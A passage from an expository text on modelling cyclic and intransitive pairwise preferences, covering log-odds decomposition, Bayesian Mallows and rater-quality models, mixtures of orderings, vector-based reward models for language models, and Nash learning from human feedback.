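| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.65 | 1.06 |

The log-odds around the circle add up to 3.18. Differences between scores add up to zero around a circle, so the cyclic part accounts for the whole 3.18. The method divides it equally among the three pairs. The scores that produce the transitive part are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. They differ slightly from the Bradley–Terry scores because this method minimises squared errors in the log-odds instead of matching wins.

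The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so we can calculate how much of the data each part explains. The squared log-odds total 4.01, of which 0.64 is transitive and 3.37, or about 84%, is cyclic. Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the remainder, the cyclic part, as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A remainder this large indicates that the ranking is unreliable.

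With more items, the cyclic part can have two components. One comes from closed triads, and the other comes from longer loops that no closed triads fill in. A count of circular triads would miss the second component. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the cycles come mainly from triads, the broad order may be sound even though the order of close neighbours is not. For example, people's combined preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first.

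In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) used simulations to test how much ignoring the cyclic part reduces accuracy. They simulated 30 comparisons of each pair among 20 items, recorded the size of each difference, and built cycles into two triads. A model with scores alone got the direction of 3.8 of the 190 pairs wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for a model that was given the locations of the cycles. But the score-only model still did better than a model with no structure, which fitted a separate number for every pair and got 8.1 wrong because it fitted the noise as well.

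A pair judged only once has infinite log-odds, so using log-odds requires repeated answers. Researchers can instead record each win as 1 and each loss as −1, as Kaiser and Serlin did with American football results in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1978). Kaiser and Serlin measured the share of the squared values that the scores explain.

That share does not by itself show how cyclic the answers are. If an assessor ranks twelve items and answers all 66 pairs without error, the scores explain only 72% of the squared values, because each answer counts as 1 but the scores must put first place farther from twelfth than from second. The remaining 28% goes into the "cyclic" part even though her answers contain no cycle. If the pairs compared form no loop, the scores explain 100% whatever the assessor answers. Kaiser and Serlin warn that a high share in such cases does not make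 the scores stable.

### What the cyclic part leaves open

Even with log-odds, a cyclic part does not mean that the preference is cyclic. The next table shows how the share varies with the choice between A and C.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic share | One possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 0% | Bradley–Terry scores 1.39 apart |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 11% | One ranking, with 20% errors on every pair |
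| 80% | 80% | 50% | 67% | One ranking, with frequent errors on A and C |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 84% | The worked example |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 100% | A cyclic preference, with 20% errors on every pair |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | 100% | Three rankings, each held a third of the time |

Singh and Davidov also distinguish answers that have a cyclic part from answers whose order runs in a circle. When A leads B by as much as B leads C, as in every row here, the majority choices stay transitive until the cyclic part exceeds two-thirds of the total. For three items, an assessor with one ranking and the same error rate on every pair has a cyclic share of 11% at any error rate between zero and one half.

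The last row describes the professor who always chose the nearest meeting place. Someone with a stable cyclic preference who makes errors a third of the time would produce the same proportions, so the decomposition is the same for both people.

Chance also adds to the cyclic part, especially when there are many items. With *n* equally good items and the same number of comparisons for every pair, the expected cyclic share from random variation alone is about (*n* − 2)/*n*, which is a third for three items and 83% for twelve. A share of 84% is therefore striking in the example but would be unremarkable for twelve similar sounds. Singh and Davidov's test for lack of fit allows for this noise.

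In the example, a standard test of this kind rejects the scores. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct and her answers were independent, a misfit this large would arise less than 1% of the time. The evidence that her preference is actually cyclic is much weaker, because it depends on C's 6 to 4 lead over A. An assessor choosing between those two items by coin toss would give C at least six wins 38% of the time.

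## Models that give each assessor a ranking and an error rate

The Bradley–Terry model can account for an assessor's contradictions only by moving the items closer together. Another approach assumes that she has a latent ranking and sometimes answers against it, and estimates both the ranking and the error rate. Thirty answers about twelve sounds are too few to do this for one listener alone, so the estimates must also draw on other listeners' answers. Crispino and colleagues built their Bayesian Mallows model for this purpose from a model of rankings that C. L. Mallows published in 1957.

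### From the group to the answers

The model has three layers. The top layer is the consensus ranking, ρ (rho). Before any answers come in, every order is equally likely to be the consensus.

The second layer is each assessor's latent ranking. The probability that she holds a particular ranking *r* falls with its distance *d* from the consensus:

P(*r*) is proportional to exp(−(α/*n*) × *d*(*r*, ρ)).

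Here *n* is the number of items, and α (alpha) describes how closely the group agrees. Every ranking is equally likely if α is zero, while nearly everyone holds the consensus ranking or one close to it if α is large.

There are several ways to measure the distance between two rankings. Suppose two people rank five films identically, except that their first and last choices are swapped. Kendall's distance counts the pairs they order differently, which is 7 out of 10. The footrule adds up how many places each film has moved, which is 8 out of a possible 12. Cayley's distance counts the swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, which is 1 out of a possible 4. Crispino and colleagues note that Cayley's distance might suit genomes, where a single swap is a small change, but that the other two are better for tastes. They used the footrule for the sounds.

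The third layer produces the answers. For each pair, the assessor contradicts her latent ranking with probability θ, which must be below 0.5. Without that limit, a group that makes 10% errors would be indistinguishable in the data from a group that holds the reverse of every ranking and makes 90% errors. Each assessor has her own ranking, but the model uses the same θ for everyone, so careless and careful assessors have the same error rate.

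### Why cycles defeat the simpler version

An earlier version of the model, which Valeria Vitelli and others published in 2018, had only the first two layers. It used the transitive closure of each assessor's answers, which is the answers plus everything that follows from them. If an assessor chose A over B and B over C, the closure adds A over C. The model allowed only rankings that agree with the whole closure.

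If she also chose C over A, her answers imply that A ranks above itself. No ranking allows that, so the model gives her answers a probability of zero. The model multiplies the probabilities of all the assessors' answers, so one contradictory assessor gives the entire data set a probability of zero. In the sound experiment, 37 of the 46 listeners contradicted themselves, and any one of them would have been enough to cause this.

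Researchers could leave those listeners out, but only nine would remain. They could also repair the answers by Slater's criterion, which means reversing as few as possible to remove the cycles. Crispino and colleagues weighed the possible rankings instead of searching for one best repair.

The error layer makes this possible because it gives every ranking some chance of having produced the answers. If a ranking contradicts *k* of an assessor's *M* answers, the probability of those answers is

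θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*M* − *k*).

With an error rate of 10%, each extra answer that contradicts the ranking makes the full set of answers nine times less probable. If we knew nothing about the group, the most probable ranking would be the one that contradicts the fewest answers, which is Slater's ranking.

### One cycle, with and without a group

Suppose an assessor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and the error rate is 10%. The rankings (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B) each contradict one answer, so her answers have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 under each. The other three rankings each contradict two answers, so the probability under each is 0.009. With no information about a group to favour any ranking, each of the first three has a posterior probability of 0.30.

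Now suppose she belongs to a group whose consensus ranking is known. We use Kendall's distance and set α/*n* to 1, so a ranking becomes about 2.7 times less likely for each pair it orders differently from the consensus.

| Latent ranking | Answers it contradicts | No group | Consensus A, B, C | Consensus C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
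| C, A, B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

If the consensus is A, B, C, the probability of that ranking rises to 0.74, and the model gives an 80% probability that her choice of C over A was a mistake. If the consensus had been B, C, A, the same three answers would have given that ranking a probability of 0.74, and the likely mistake would have been A over B. Her answers are equally compatible with all three rankings, so any difference in their probabilities comes from the consensus. Sometimes the consensus doesn't favour a single ranking. If it is C, B, A, two of the three rankings are one step away from it, and each has a probability of 0.40.

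Her answers still carry some information. Before she answered, her group membership alone gave the ranking (A, B, C) a probability of 0.49. The most likely alternatives were its neighbours (A, C, B) and (B, A, C), at 0.18 each. Both contradict two of her answers, so each drops to 0.03.

### Fitting the model by sampling

In practice the consensus, α and θ are all unknown, along with every listener's ranking. There are far too many combinations for a computer to try them all. Crispino and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the combinations in small random steps and, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to its probability. The computer starts from a guess at every unknown and then repeats four steps:

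1. Swap two items in the consensus. If this brings the consensus closer to the listeners' current rankings in total, keep the swap. If it takes it further away, keep the swap with probability exp(−(α/*n*) × the increase in distance).
2. Propose a slightly different α, and keep or reject it by a similar rule.
3. Draw a new θ from a distribution centred close to the share of answers that contradict the listeners' current rankings. If 138 of the 1,380 answers do, the new θ will nearly always fall between 8% and 12%.
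4. Swap two items in each listener's ranking. Whether to keep the swap depends on how it changes both the distance from the consensus and the number of her answers that the ranking contradicts.

The second step sums over all possible rankings, but many of them are equally far from the consensus. With twelve items, the footrule distance can take only 37 values, so the sum can be computed from the number of rankings at each distance.

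For the sound data, Crispino and colleagues discarded the first 200,000 rounds, which still depend on the starting guess, and used the next million. The share of those million rounds in which a listener's ranking places one sound above another estimates the probability that her true ranking does.

The assessor with seven answers about five items illustrates the fourth step. She preferred E to everything else, B to A, C to B and A to C. If her current ranking is E, D, C, B, A, it contradicts only her choice of A over C. Swapping D and E would also contradict her choice of E over D, so with an error rate of 10% it would make her answers nine times less probable. Swapping C and D would contradict no further answers, because she never compared them. When her answers leave an order open like this, only the distance from the group's consensus matters.

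### How well it recovers a known ranking

Crispino and colleagues tested the model on simulated assessors whose rankings they knew. In one series, they drew 40 latent rankings of ten items around a consensus, gave each assessor about 25 of the 45 pairs, and reversed each answer with probability θ. For each assessor, they took the three items most likely, according to the fitted model, to be her top three. They counted a success if all three were in her true top five. Picking three items at random would succeed about 8% of the time.

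| Error rate | Successes out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 35 | 87.5% |
| 15% | 30 | 75% |
| 20% | 29 | 72.5% |

Each row describes one simulated data set. In another series, the model succeeded for 39 of the 40 assessors on a data set with the same settings as the 10% row. A difference of four assessors can therefore arise by chance, so the general decline is more informative than any single figure.

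Raising the average number of pairs each assessor answered from 15 to 35 increased the share from 85% to 100%. Adding assessors did not increase it. With ten items, the share fell from 88% with 20 assessors to 75% with 120. With 25 items and about 50 answers each, it stayed between 44% and 46% whether there were 100 assessors or 300, though random picks would succeed less than 1% of the time. Extra assessors generally make the consensus easier to estimate, but their answers cannot show where one particular person departs from it.

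All these simulated assessors had a true ranking and made errors of the kind the model assumes. The tests therefore measure how well the model finds an existing ranking, but do not cover assessors who have none.

### Errors that depend on closeness

The second error model of Crispino and colleagues lets the chance of a mistake fall as the two items lie further apart in the assessor's latent ranking. If they are *k* places apart, the chance is

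1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁ × (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 2))).

The first number, β₀, sets the error rate for neighbouring items, and the slope β₁ sets how quickly that rate falls as items get further apart in the assessor's ranking. With twelve items, β₀ = 1.1 and β₁ = 5, an assessor makes a mistake on 25% of neighbouring pairs, 4% of pairs five places apart and 0.2% of comparisons between her first and last items. If the slope is zero, the error rate is the same for every pair.

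In their supplement, Crispino and colleagues simulated 100 assessors making errors of this kind and fitted both models. By the same top-three measure, each model succeeded for 85% to 94% of assessors across eight comparisons, and the two never differed by more than four percentage points. They suggest that requiring a transitive latent ranking is such a strong constraint that the exact form of the errors hardly matters. The measure is also lenient, since confusing two neighbouring items will rarely put an item from outside the top five into the estimated top three.

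The main text also reports that when the researchers fitted the second model to data simulated from it, the estimated slope was close to zero. The supplement gives the true slope as 5 in one set of simulations, so an estimate near zero there would mean that the method had missed an effect the researchers had built in. The near-zero estimate therefore does not show that closeness has no effect on errors.

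A possible reason is that when an assessor reverses two neighbouring items, the model can put them in that order in the latent ranking, so the answer no longer counts as an error. The mistakes that still appear as contradictions tend to involve items further apart, which makes errors on similar items look rarer than they are. The estimated error rate could be too low for the same reason. Sørensen and colleagues included only the constant-rate version in their 2019 software, which is a reasonable choice for estimating rankings but can't be used to find out which pairs people get wrong.

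### Three groups of listeners

Since the group breaks ties, it matters who belongs to it. Crispino and colleagues did not expect all 46 listeners to agree on what makes a sound seem human, so they extended the model to several groups, each with its own consensus and its own α. They tried one to seven groups and chose three, because adding more improved the fit much less and the sample was small.

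| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of listeners | 31% | 33% | 37% |
| Top-ranked sound | No variation in pitch or volume | Movement in space flattened | Full version of the movement |
| Rank of the full version | 12th | 8th | 1st |
| Rank of the version without pitch or volume variation | 1st | 11th | 11th |

Listeners in the third group responded to all the cues that accompany real movement. Those in the first seem to have found changes in pitch and volume distracting, while those in the second liked such changes but preferred slower, calmer movement. The groups' nearly equal shares are partly due to the prior, which has the same effect as adding 20 imaginary listeners to each group, when there were only 46 real listeners in total.

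How the model resolves a cycle depends on the listener's group. If a listener's contradictions involve the full version and the version without pitch or volume variation, the model will probably rank the full version lower for a member of the first group and higher for a member of the third. The model assigns her to a group using the same answers that contain the contradictions, but most listeners belonged clearly to one group.

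A listener's estimated ranking could differ from her group's consensus. One listener in the first group very probably had the version played through a single speaker among her top four, although her group ranked it eleventh. The estimated rankings also fitted information that the model had not used. Listeners who scored higher on a questionnaire about spatial sound were more likely to have the full version near the top, and those with more musical training were more likely to have two versions without pitch or volume variation near the bottom. These associations suggest that the rankings reflect real differences between listeners, but they cannot confirm that every contradiction was a mistake.

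### Personal scores instead of personal rankings

A referee of the paper suggested combining individuals and a group differently, by giving each assessor her own Bradley–Terry scores, which would vary around a group average for each item. Crispino and colleagues call this a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model.

This model takes a cycle as a sign that the assessor finds all three items harder to tell apart, whereas the Mallows model would attribute it to a slip on one pair. Suppose the group averages for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, and individuals typically differ from each average by about one point. An assessor then answers A over B, B over C and C over A, once each. Her most probable scores become 0.59, 0 and −0.59. These keep the group's order but are closer together, so her chance of choosing A over C falls from 88% to 77%.

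Either could be right, and repeated answers would help to decide between them. If she is close to indifferent, her answers should vary on all three pairs. Crispino and colleagues developed the hierarchical model and discuss its use for repeated comparisons, but found that it did poorly compared with their own on sparse data. This is probably because a listener who answers each pair at most once reveals the direction of her preferences but very little about their size. The model must estimate twelve scores for her from thirty answers, so the estimates depend heavily on the prior.

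### A reliability score for each rater

The Mallows model gives everyone a personal ranking and the same error rate. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, do the opposite. In their model, all assessors share one set of Bradley–Terry scores, and each has a personal quality *q* between 0 and 1. With probability *q* she answers according to the shared scores, and otherwise she tosses a coin:

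P(she chooses A over B) = *q* × (Bradley–Terry probability) + (1 − *q*) × 1/2.

An assessor with a quality of 0.8 answers at random a fifth of the time. Half of those random answers are wrong, so her error rate is about 10% even on obvious pairs.

The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that each answer was a real judgement rather than a coin toss. Then it re-estimates the scores and the assessors' qualities, weighting each answer by that probability. Suppose the current scores give A a 90% chance of beating B, and the assessor's quality is 0.8. Her answer counts as 0.88 of a win if she chooses A, but 0.44 if she chooses B. Her new quality is roughly the average of these weights over all her answers, so disagreeing with the shared scores lowers her quality, which makes her later disagreements count for even less. At a quality of 0.3, choosing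 A would count as 0.44 of a win and choosing B as 0.08.

Aczel and colleagues tested the method on several collections of human judgements, including a new one in which screened and unscreened raters compared compressed images. They resampled each collection many times and checked how often the same item came first. With all the image raters included, the same image came first in 99% of resamples under their method, compared with 75% under a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that treats all raters alike. With only the screened raters, both methods reached about 99%, so their method's advantage came from how it handles poor raters. The complete rankings were about equally stable under both methods.

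Stability is a weaker goal than accuracy, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time. The image data allowed an outside check on accuracy, because the original reference image should look best. Using only the unscreened raters' answers, the paper's method ranked the original first, but the two comparison methods did not.

For matters of taste there is no such check, so a low quality score is hard to interpret. A rater who tosses a coin for every pair will often contradict herself, while one who carefully answers in the opposite order to everyone else never will. Leaving aside the influence of the prior, the model gives both a quality of zero, because neither rater's answers follow the shared scores.

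Aczel and colleagues report that raters who agreed more with the final ranking received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.72 among the unscreened raters. They take this as a sign that the model identifies unreliable people, but a strong correlation was to be expected because the quality parameter measures agreement with the shared scores. Some unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. They may have answered carelessly or looked for something different in the images. Counting each rater's own cycles, or repeating some of their pairs, would help distinguish these explanations.

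### Several orderings in one source

All the models so far give each assessor only one ranking or one set of scores, so they do not fit a person who switches between orders, like the professor with her three timetables. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) introduces a model that gives a single source several orderings. Before each answer, the source draws one of its orderings at random, each with its own probability. It then answers by the Bradley–Terry formula for that ordering, except that it occasionally answers by coin toss instead.

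The sources were seven language models, which can answer the same question many times without remembering it. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in up to four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair with four wordings and in both orders.

The answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would allow, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. This rules out a single set of scores with the same kind of noise for every item, but the assessor could still have a single ranking. An assessor who finds some pairs much harder than others can violate strong stochastic transitivity while still satisfying weak stochastic transitivity.

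The more direct evidence comes from a test in which Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers to a fifth of the pairs, fitted their model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of orderings varied widely. Answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B required only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

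A mixture model can turn recurring mistakes into what look like coherent alternative rankings, so an additional ordering may not reflect a different point of view. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, two orderings that together accounted for 41% of the answers placed Denver third, while the main ordering placed it forty-first. Denver is actually nineteenth. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and acknowledge that their model cannot separate several orderings from errors that affect related items together.

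Chawla and colleagues fitted the same model to human answers about the moral dilemmas and found three main orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, gave priority to children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, gave priority to doctors and executives. Because the answers were pooled from many people, the orderings may belong to different people, so the result is not evidence that any individual switches between orderings.

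To apply the model to one person, researchers would need many repeated answers from her. They would also have to change the assumption that each answer comes from a freshly drawn ordering. That assumption suits a language model that starts each conversation anew, but the evidence from gambles suggests that people keep an ordering for a while before moving to another. A version for people should therefore hold the ordering fixed within a session.

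### When the ranking is not there

A group's consensus can also count against an assessor who disagrees with it. Suppose the consensus is again A, B, C, with a 10% error rate and α/*n* equal to 1. One assessor answers all three pairs in line with the consensus and another answers all three the opposite way, so both are consistent. The Mallows model gives the first assessor's ranking a probability of 92% and the second's 55%. Without the group, each would have had 80%.

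The dissenter can overcome this by giving more answers. If she judges the three pairs again and answers the same way, the probability of her ranking rises to about 94%. In a sparse design she may not have the opportunity. If she judges only one pair and chooses C over A, there is a 62% chance, according to the model, that she really ranks C higher. In a more uniform group, with α/*n* equal to 2.5, the chance is 10%, so under the model her one dissenting answer is very probably a mistake. In the simulations of Crispino and colleagues, predictions about unseen pairs were also slightly better for assessors close to the consensus.

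More answers don't help when a person's preference is cyclic. After one pass through the pairs, the model gave the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.74. However many times she repeats the same cyclic answers, that probability rises no higher than 0.79 if the error rate stays at 10%. Her answers rule out the three rankings that contradict two of them, but cannot distinguish between the three that contradict one, so the group still determines which of those three is most probable. After ten passes, the most probable explanation would be that she had made the same mistake about A and C ten times in a row, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening at that error rate.

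Fitting the model does not by itself reveal that no ranking fits her answers, because the model can only compare rankings with each other. The error rate is little help either, because the model estimates a single rate for the whole group, and one unusual person among many careful ones barely changes it. Estimated from her answers alone, the rate would be about one third, since every ranking contradicts at least one of the three answers in each pass.

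A mixture of orderings has the advantage that enough repeated answers can show that it fails. Any mixture of transitive orders must satisfy the triangle inequality, which limits the average probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A to two thirds. If an assessor makes each of those choices 90% of the time, no mixture can match her answers.

A similar check works for the Mallows model. If the consensus is A, B, C and an assessor has given one circle, the model predicts that she will give the same circle again about 8% of the time. If her preference is cyclic and she makes 10% errors, she will repeat it 73% of the time. A researcher could repeat the three pairs for every assessor with a circular triad and compare the number of repeated circles with the model's prediction. A large excess would show that some of these assessors have no ranking for the model to estimate.

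## Models that keep cycles as part of the preference

Unlike the models described so far, which turn a cycle of answers into an order, some models can reproduce the cycle. Instead of assuming that each item has a single score, they make the weaker assumption that the two probabilities for a pair add up to 100%, so if A has a 70% chance against B, then B has a 30% chance against A. The log-odds of A over B are therefore the negative of the log-odds of B over A, a property called antisymmetry.

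The simplest such model has a separate number for every pair, but it cannot predict the answer for a pair that nobody has compared. AI developers have trained language models to read two responses together and estimate which one people prefer. These pair models can represent cycles and handle new responses. However, comparing 100 responses in all pairs takes 4,950 readings, while a reward model needs only 100. The estimate can also change when the two responses swap places.

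### A vector for each item

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector, a short list of numbers. With two numbers per response, A has the vector (*a*₁, *a*₂) and B has (*b*₁, *b*₂), and the log-odds of A over B are

*s*(A over B) = *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁.

The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of *s*, so the model is always antisymmetric.

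If we draw the vectors as arrows from a common centre, *s* equals the product of their lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. Each item is therefore favoured over those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three arrows of length 1, spaced a third of a turn apart, form a cycle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

For A over B, *s* is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which gives a probability of 70%. The same calculation gives 70% for B over C and for C over A. Lengthening all three arrows to 1.59 raises each probability to 90%.

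The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which every vector's second number is 1. For (*a*, 1) and (*b*, 1), the formula gives *a* − *b*, the difference between the two scores. All these vectors point into the same half of the plane, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

Vectors can also match the choices of the assessor who preferred A to B 8 times in 10, B to C 8 times and C to A 6 times. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1.39) and (−1, −0.41) reproduce all three proportions. But this fit is weak evidence that her preference is cyclic, because two-dimensional vectors can reproduce any three log-odds. If she had judged each pair only once and given cyclic answers by mistake, the model would fit them as easily as answers that reflected a real cyclic preference.

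With more items, two numbers per item can no longer represent every pattern. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any table of log-odds if the vectors have enough entries. Using fewer entries limits how much noise the model can fit.

To apply the method to text, they add an output layer that turns each prompt and response into a vector. Another layer uses the prompt to weight each pair of numbers in the vector. Training uses the reward model's loss, with *s* in place of the difference between two rewards. The model processes each response only once, so it needs about as much compute as a reward model.

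To test the vector model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with AI ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They built cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. On four such data sets of 216 to 363 examples, the vector model predicted 100% of the choices and a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. A model that gives each response one score can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so the reward model could not have exceeded 67%. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same data sets. The result shows that the vector model can learn cycles made by a fixed rule, but not that people's preferences contain them.

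### Adding a score back

Two-dimensional vectors cannot represent an item that beats everything in a cycle. Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than A, B and C. All three would have to lie within half a turn anticlockwise from D, but arrows that form a cycle always spread over more than half a turn. Vectors with more dimensions can solve the problem in this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there are some larger cycles for which no item can beat every member.

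In May 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proposed adding an ordinary score to the vectors:

*s*(A over B) = (score of A − score of B) + (vector product of A and B).

If D's score is high enough, D beats the other three, while the vector product keeps the cycle among those three. The formula has the same form as the split of log-odds into transitive and cyclic parts, but here a language model computes both parts, so it can also compute them for responses that were not in its training data.

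Huang and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data built from UltraFeedback, with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognise the best response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. A model using two-dimensional vectors alone never learned the cycle. The combined model learned to recognise the best response faster than a model using four-dimensional vectors and finished with higher accuracy.

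They then trained all the models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy for versions built on the language models Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion).

| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Two-dimensional vectors | 55.3% | 70.1% |
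| Four-dimensional vectors | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Score and two-dimensional vectors | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Score and four-dimensional vectors | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The combined model did best, but only by about one point. Differences of this size may be partly noise. Huang and colleagues had limited vector length to help the model, yet removing the limit raised one of the Llama averages by 0.6 points. They also single out a category of questions with several equally valid answers, where the combined Llama model scored 74.5% and its best rival 73.5%. The percentages in this category fit a total of 102 questions, so the lead was one question.

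The measured advantage of vectors also depends on the baseline. On the original RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues had reported 82.3% for vectors and 74.9% for Bradley–Terry with the Gemma model. When Huang and colleagues trained both again, they got 81.0% and 79.8%, so most of the earlier gap disappeared. These benchmarks also treat some answers as correct and others as wrong, so a higher score shows better recognition of good answers, which may have nothing to do with cycles.

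The combined model also improved the training of a chatbot. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using only the score in the first round and then gradually adding the vectors. With preferences from the Gemma-based combined model, the chatbot won 44.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after adjustment for length, and 43.0% without the gradual schedule. It won 40.1% with Bradley–Terry preferences and 40.3% with vectors alone, both without the gradual schedule. The gains were smaller with the Llama-based models, where the chatbot won 41.9% with the combined model, 40.6% with Bradley–Terry and 41.1% with vectors alone. Another AI model judged the comparisons, and it agreed with a human evaluator on 442 of 500 test pairs.

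The two parts of the formula do not fully separate ranking from cycles. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Some of the ordinary ranking had therefore ended up in the vectors, so the size of the vector part cannot be used to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Why these models are harder to fit

A model is fitted by searching for the parameters that maximise its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. If the log-likelihood is concave, every local maximum is also a global one, so a computer that keeps moving uphill approaches the best fit. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no model that computes each probability from the two items' own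 parameters can both have a concave log-likelihood and represent cycles.

The reason fits into a few lines. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the parameters of the three items, *m* their average, and *f*(*a*, *b*) the probability of A over B. If we average the pairs (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*) and (*c*, *a*), we get (*m*, *m*), because each item appears once on each side. For a concave function, the value at an average is at least the average of the values:

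log *f*(*m*, *m*) ≥ [log P(A over B) + log P(B over C) + log P(C over A)] / 3.

An item has a 50% chance against an identical one, so *f*(*m*, *m*) is 1/2. The product of the three probabilities therefore cannot exceed 1/8, so they cannot all be above 1/2.

The result applies to vector models, but not to a model with a separate probability for every pair. When fitting a vector model, the search may therefore stop at a local maximum that is not the best fit, and a different starting point may give a different answer. If every vector starts at zero, the search cannot move, because changing any one vector leaves all the products at zero. A researcher who finds no cycle then cannot be sure whether the data contain none or the search missed it. Running the search from several starting points makes a miss less likely but does not rule it out.

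Makhijani and Ugander report that an earlier model with two vectors per item improved only modestly on Bradley–Terry when the vectors had few dimensions. It did well with many dimensions, but then needed about as many parameters as there were pairs. Their own model gives each item several scores, usually three, and the item that wins on most of them wins the comparison, with some random noise. The person choosing flats by rent, size and commute uses this rule. The model can represent any pairwise probabilities for three items, but its log-likelihood is not concave either.

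The added difficulty is smaller for AI developers. The neural network that computes an ordinary reward already makes the fitting problem non-concave, so they have no guarantee of finding the best fit even with a model that excludes cycles.

### What to aim for when no item is best

A cycle leaves a developer without an obvious target, because every response loses to another. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) suggest aiming for a mixture of responses that no rival mixture beats on average. They treat the choice as a game between two players who each pick a mixture. The best mixture has the highest possible worst-case win rate, which is always 50% because a rival can copy the mixture. Game theorists call this solution a Nash equilibrium.

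In the running example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium gives A with probability 3/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 3/7. Against a rival that always gives A, it wins

3/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 0.2 + 3/7 × 0.6 = 0.5.

The 0.5 in the first term is for A against itself. The same calculation gives 50% against B and against C. By contrast, Bradley–Terry scores rank A first. A language model trained only to maximise them would always give A, which loses to C 60% of the time.

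If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium gives only that response, so a few changed answers can alter it abruptly. If C had won 4 of its 10 comparisons with A instead of 6, A would have beaten both rivals, and C's share would have dropped from 3/7 to zero. Munos and colleagues describe the equilibrium as less sensitive than reward maximisation to changes in the population. This holds in their example, which has three nearly equal groups of people, but not when a small change in the data creates or removes a cycle.

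A language model can produce a mixture by giving different answers to the same prompt. In the method of Munos and colleagues, the model and an opponent each generate a response. A preference model estimates the chance that people would prefer the language model's response, and training makes that response more likely if the chance is high. Playing only against its current self could make the model cycle without settling, so the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one. A penalty for moving away from the original ensures that exactly one equilibrium exists, and Munos and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method converges to it.

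Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat a model trained on rewards in about 60% of comparisons. They say the experiment shows how to apply the method, not that it is superior, because they did not tune the methods fully and the two approaches learned from different preference models.

Whether the equilibrium is a good target also depends on what caused the cycle. If the assessor in the example really ranks the responses A, B, C, and C's lead over A was due to chance, the mixture gives her C, her least favourite, three times in seven. If her preference really is cyclic, the mixture is defensible, but she normally sees one response at a time and may not want it chosen for being hard to beat in repeated contests.

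### Whose cycles do the models fit?

Munos et al., Zhang et al. and Huang et al. all cite Tversky's work on individuals when they argue that preferences can be intransitive. But Munos et al. model the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, and they acknowledge that these probabilities can form a cycle even if every individual's preferences are transitive.

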